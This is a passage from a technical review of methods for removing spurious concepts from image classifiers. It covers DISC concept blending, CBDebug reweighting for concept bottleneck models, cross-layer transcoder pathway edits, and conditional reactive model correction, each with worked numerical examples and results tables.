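A repair based on the data view would change the pictures. In the invented counts for fireboats and fountains, 60% of fireboat pictures and 20% of fountain pictures had a jet. Adding a jet to 400 more of the 1,000 fountain pictures would make jets equally common in both classes, so a jet would no longer be evidence for either.

DISC, which Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) present in *Discover and Cure*, automates this without being told which concept is the problem:

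1. Generate 200 pictures for each of 224 concepts, and compute a concept activation vector $v_i$ for each concept.
2. Use an ordinary trained network to divide the pictures of each class into clusters. Combine one cluster from each class into an "environment", a subset of the data with its own mix of surroundings.
3. For each environment $j$, compute the gradient $M_j$ of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. Its product with $v_i$ measures how strongly training on that environment alone would tie the concept to each class.
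4. Find the class $y$ with the strongest tie overall, and score the concept by how much that tie varies between environments:

$$S_i = \operatorname{Var}_j\big[(v_i \cdot M_j^\top)_y\big]$$

5. Blend pictures of high-scoring concepts into training pictures of the other classes, keep the labels, and train on the result. Then return to step 3.

Suppose the strength of association with "cat" in three environments is 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 for "bed", and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55 for "pointed ears". The variances are 0.107 and 0.002, so DISC would blend beds into pictures of dogs, but not pointed ears. The score depends on the concept being present in some cat pictures and absent from others. If every cat were on a bed, the bed would look as stable as the ears, a limit that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It also seems possible for DISC to treat a real part of an animal as spurious, such as a peacock's fanned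 tail, because it is visible in only some pictures.

On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog images with different surroundings, DISC raised worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 73.5%. On Waterbirds, it rose from 63.7% to 88.7%, but the researchers also gave extra weight to rare combinations of bird and background. The extra weight alone raised accuracy to 76.2%, half of the gain. On satellite images, worst-group accuracy rose only from 32.3% to 36.1%.

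When Wu and colleagues removed the relevant concepts, "bed" and "sofa", from the list, the top concepts for cats became "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley", and worst-group accuracy on MetaShift fell by only 0.2 points. This is convenient in practice, but it makes a successful repair weak evidence that any particular named concept caused the errors. Blending in randomly chosen concepts did worse than DISC, so the choice of concepts matters to some extent.

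### Concepts that come back after removal

Removing a concept is easiest in a concept bottleneck model, because the model predicts the class only from a list of named concepts and a person can delete one. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, six people deleted the concepts they considered spurious from two models, Post-hoc CBM and PIP-Net. Post-hoc CBM uses roughly 10 to 30 concepts described in words, and PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 recurring image patches. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

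| Repair | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% |
| Removal only | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Removal and retraining with new weights for the pictures | 55.6% | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| The same, with concepts also blended or pasted in | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% |

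Removal alone made Post-hoc CBM clearly worse. According to the paper, this model has few concepts and had relied mostly on the background instead of the useful ones, so removal left it little to base its predictions on. Ordinary retraining didn't solve the problem, because the model switched to other concepts that carried the same information. In one example, the top five concepts for "landbird" included "forest" and "tree" before removal, and "bamboo" after removal and retraining.

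The better results came from making the deleted concepts uninformative in the training data. The method, CBDebug, first scores every training picture for those concepts. It makes a second copy of the data with the labels shuffled, so that concepts and labels are unrelated, and trains a classifier to tell the two versions apart. If the classifier gives a picture a probability $\eta$ of coming from the shuffled version, the picture gets the weight

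$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A waterbird on a beach is typical of the real data and might have $\eta = 0.2$, which gives it a weight of 0.25. A waterbird among bamboo might have $\eta = 0.8$, which gives it a weight of 4, so it would count 16 times as much. CBDebug also adds images of the deleted concepts to pictures with low weights.

These results suggest that the errors come from the training data more than from a single bad weight, since a model retrained on the same pictures learned the same shortcut through a concept with a different name. However, the gains for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds are imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 16 points between sessions.

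### Editing the pathways between concepts

If the association forms in earlier layers, a repair has to find it there. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trace how concepts in one layer of a vision transformer influence concepts in later layers. Each layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the numbers for every patch of the picture. They train a separate network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate all these blocks at once:

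$$z^l = \varphi(W_{\text{enc}}^l\, x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, z^{l'}$$

Here $x^l$ is the input to the block in layer $l$, and $\hat y^l$ is the approximation of the block's output. The list $z^l$ has 6,144 entries, nearly all zero for any given input, and each entry should stand for one concept. The function $\varphi$ sets small values to zero. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes one layer at a time, the transcoder also records what each concept adds to every later layer.

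The weight of the link from concept $s$ to a later concept $t$ is the dot product of what $s$ adds to the layers in between and what $t$ responds to:

$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle, \qquad \hat w_{s\to t} = P(\text{both active})\; w_{s\to t}$$

The raw weight $w$ can be large for two unrelated concepts whose directions happen to overlap, so Chen and colleagues multiply it by how often the two are active together. A link with a raw weight of 2.0 between concepts that are active together 1% of the time then has an adjusted weight of 0.02, which is less than the 0.20 for a link with a raw weight of 0.5 between concepts that are active together 40% of the time.

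To check that these links matter, they took 50 ImageNet classes, chose the ten earlier concepts with the strongest links for each, and set those concepts to their average values.

| Model | No change | Ten random concepts | Ten chosen by $\hat w$ | Ten chosen by $w$ | Ten chosen by co-activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% | 48% | 50% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% | 67% | 72% |
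| Supervised transformer | 70% | 66% | 44% | 60% | 62% |

The result is very clear for CLIP, because replacing random concepts did no harm. The other two models lost a few points even with random concepts, and DINO lost only 14 points with the chosen ones.

Chen and colleagues find spurious links by looking for concepts that have a high weight for a class but are rarely active in pictures of that class, which they draw from three collections. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this turned up "graffiti" for "freight car" and "bird feeder" for "hummingbird", the same associations that Neuhaus and colleagues had found with a different method. But an accidental overlap between unrelated concepts would also produce a high weight and rare co-activation. Two known examples don't show how often the search returns such overlaps instead of spurious links, so each new link would still need to be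 tested on pictures.

Their repair for Waterbirds finds the concepts that are active both in pictures with water backgrounds and in pictures with land backgrounds. These presumably describe the birds, and the method sets all other concepts to their averages. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with a sparse autoencoder reached only 53% on waterbirds on land. Removing an equal number of random active concepts lowered accuracy on that group to 22%, so the choice of concepts mattered.

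Chen and colleagues don't report results for landbirds on water, so they can't rule out that the repair simply made the model more likely to answer "waterbird". That change would improve results for waterbirds on land and slightly worsen them for landbirds on land. The improvement also doesn't show that the error arose before the last layer, since retraining the last layer works well on this dataset too. Another limitation is that the transcoder only indirectly captures attention, the mechanism that moves information between patches.

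### When one class's shortcut defines another class

A network may learn to treat hurdles as evidence for "horse", because horses in photographs often jump over them. Hurdles often have stripes, so the direction for "hurdle" may overlap with the direction for "stripes". Suppressing the hurdle direction would then make zebras harder to recognise. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Reactive Model Correction* to illustrate a general problem with removing concepts, but they did not test it experimentally.

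The standard correction they start from changes a layer's activations $a$ for every picture:

$$h(a) = a - v v^\top (a - \bar a)$$

where $v$ is the concept direction, scaled to length one, and $\bar a$ is the average for pictures without the concept. This sets the amount of the concept to its normal level. If $\bar a$ is zero and the two directions have a cosine of 0.6, a zebra with a stripe reading of 5 keeps only 5 × (1 − 0.36) = 3.2. If it needed more than 4 to beat "horse", it now gets the wrong label.

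Stripes themselves could be spurious for "horse" but essential for "zebra", so even perfectly separate directions would not solve the whole problem. A correction inside the network removes stripes for both classes, and so does a penalty that gives all classes the same weight for a concept, like the one Păduraru and colleagues use. SpuFix avoids this because it changes only one class's logit.

Bareeva and colleagues keep the internal correction but apply it only when the network predicts the class associated with the concept, when a detector finds the concept in the picture, or when both conditions hold. The correction then doesn't remove the stripes from a zebra that the network labels "zebra". They tested this on artificial birds, with ten background objects as spurious concepts, and on skin lesions with plasters, pen marks and reflections. The table shows accuracy on pictures without the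 spurious concepts when both conditions are required.

| Network and pictures | No correction | Always on | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, birds | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG16, birds | 91.8% | 4.6% | 91.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, birds | 86.6% | 10.7% | 83.4% |
| ResNet18, skin | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16, skin | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

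The always-on correction does a lot of damage, and the conditions prevent nearly all of it. But a correction that never switched on would look just as good in this table, so the pictures that do contain the concept are a more important test. When the researchers added a reflection to every skin picture, the conditional version raised VGG16's accuracy only from 20.1% to 27.4%, while the always-on version raised it to 56.8%. The conditions presumably failed to trigger the correction in many pictures that needed it. For ResNet18, the conditional version barely changed accuracy, from 50.1% to 50.3%, although using the predicted class as the only condition raised it to 59.5%.

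In another experiment, a green box in the picture made the networks choose the wrong one of two birds. For ResNet18, correcting only when the detector found the box raised accuracy on those pictures from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowered it on the others by about one percentage point. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, neither the always-on nor the conditional correction fixed the error. Removing a single direction was therefore enough in only one of the three architectures, although all were trained on the same pictures.

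The conditions also give little protection against errors that occur when one class's concept appears beside another class's object. If a hurdle makes the network label a zebra "horse", the predicted class is "horse" and the hurdle is present, so the correction switches on and weakens both the hurdle and the stripes. Whether the zebra then gets the right label depends on which of the two the correction weakens more.

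### From a repair back to a cause

Balancing the training pictures is the most reliable repair in these studies. Its success doesn't favour the data view over the training view, because both require the concept and the class to appear together in those pictures. The views make different predictions only when either the pictures or the training method is held fixed. Hill and colleagues kept the method fixed and found that the results depended on the balance of the pictures. Whitening and equal margins change the method but not the pictures, and their results show that the method matters too.

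If an edit inside the network reduces the errors and random edits of the same size don't, the edited features contributed to the errors. This doesn't show how the network came to use those features. The result would look the same whether the edit removed a link learned from false labels, like the one between forks and "cicada", or a link based on resemblance.

When removing a concept doesn't reduce errors, the result is harder to interpret. The concept may have been harmless, its direction may have been inaccurate, another concept may have taken its place, or the model may have learned too little about the object. The misleading background in Waterbirds certainly causes errors, because the dataset was designed to include it, yet deleting the background concepts from Post-hoc CBM lowered worst-group accuracy.

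None of these studies reports a repair of the peafowl error. One could subtract the firemen's contribution from "fire truck" alone and count how many of the generated pictures return to "peafowl". If most did, the network would still have been detecting the bird's features, but the firemen would have raised the score for "fire truck" above the score for "peafowl". If the pictures went to a third label instead, the firemen would also have weakened the network's recognition of the bird, and changing the weights for "fire truck" would not be enough to fix the error.
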